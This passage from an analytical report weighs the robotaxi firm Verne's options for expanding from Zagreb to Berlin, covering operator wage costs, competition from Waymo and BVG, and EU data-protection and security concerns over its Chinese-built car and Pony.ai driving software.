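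Verne would also need a depot with chargers, people to clean and repair the cars, and a team to recover them when they get stuck. If it began in Berlin with safety operators paid an assumed €25 an hour, running ten cars for 14 hours a day would cost about €1.3 million a year in wages. At the €15 assumed for Zagreb, the same hours would cost about €770,000. Starting in Berlin would therefore be more expensive, but Verne would also save more by removing the operators.

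The car, the core driving software, the booking app, Uber's platform, the training material and the incident routines all carry over to a new city, as does part of the safety evidence. A record from Zagreb would give some evidence of how the system handles trams and rain, but little evidence of how it would handle a confusing junction in Berlin.

Waymo is also preparing to enter Berlin, its second German city after Munich, according to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Prepares For Berlin*, who cites internal documents obtained by manager magazin on Waymo's talks with the city administration. The city's own transport company, BVG, planned to carry test groups in five self-driving electric minibuses from early 2026, with a safety officer on board, according to The Berliner's *BVG launches pilot project for self-driving minibuses* (2025). Verne was the well-known local company in Zagreb, but in Berlin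 it would be a small foreign one, competing for officials' time with Waymo, whose cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles without a driver.

### Chinese cars and Chinese software

Verne's current robotaxi is a Chinese car with a Chinese driving system. newmobility.news (2026) wrote at the launch that this raises security concerns and that such technology always unsettles European officials.

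One worry is that a robotaxi films streets, faces and number plates all day, and its recordings could show who visits a ministry or when a barracks changes its guard. Another is that whoever can send software updates to a fleet could in principle stop every car at once or make them drive badly. There is no public evidence that Pony.ai has misused its access to data or software. The concern is that a Chinese company might be unable to refuse an order from its government.

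The EU does not appear to have banned Chinese driving systems, but its data protection law already applies to the cars' recordings. Sending personal data to China requires safeguards, and letting an engineer in Guangzhou open a file stored in Zagreb can count as sending it. Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, largely because staff in China could view European users' data from there. Pony.ai needs recordings to correct its driving system's mistakes, so Verne has to decide which ones Pony.ai's engineers may see and whether to blur the faces first.

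In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a cybersecurity law that would let the EU restrict high-risk foreign suppliers in 18 sectors, including connected and automated vehicles. The European Parliament and the member states must approve it before it takes effect. The United States has gone further by barring Chinese driving software from new passenger cars starting with model year 2027.

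A European ban on Chinese driving systems would affect many companies besides Verne. It would stop a large share of the continent's trials, including those in Luxembourg, Munich, Madrid and the Furttal, which makes a sudden ban less likely. A milder rule could require companies to store data in Europe and let a European company check every update before it reaches the cars. Croatia's requirement that remote operators work inside the country does not provide this check, because the operators do not inspect the software.

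Such a rule might even help Verne, because Pony.ai would need a trusted local company to hold the data and approve the updates. An outright ban would take every car Verne now uses off the road. Verne could then buy a system from Wayve or go back to Mobileye, but it would also need a new car and would probably have to put the operators back behind the wheel.
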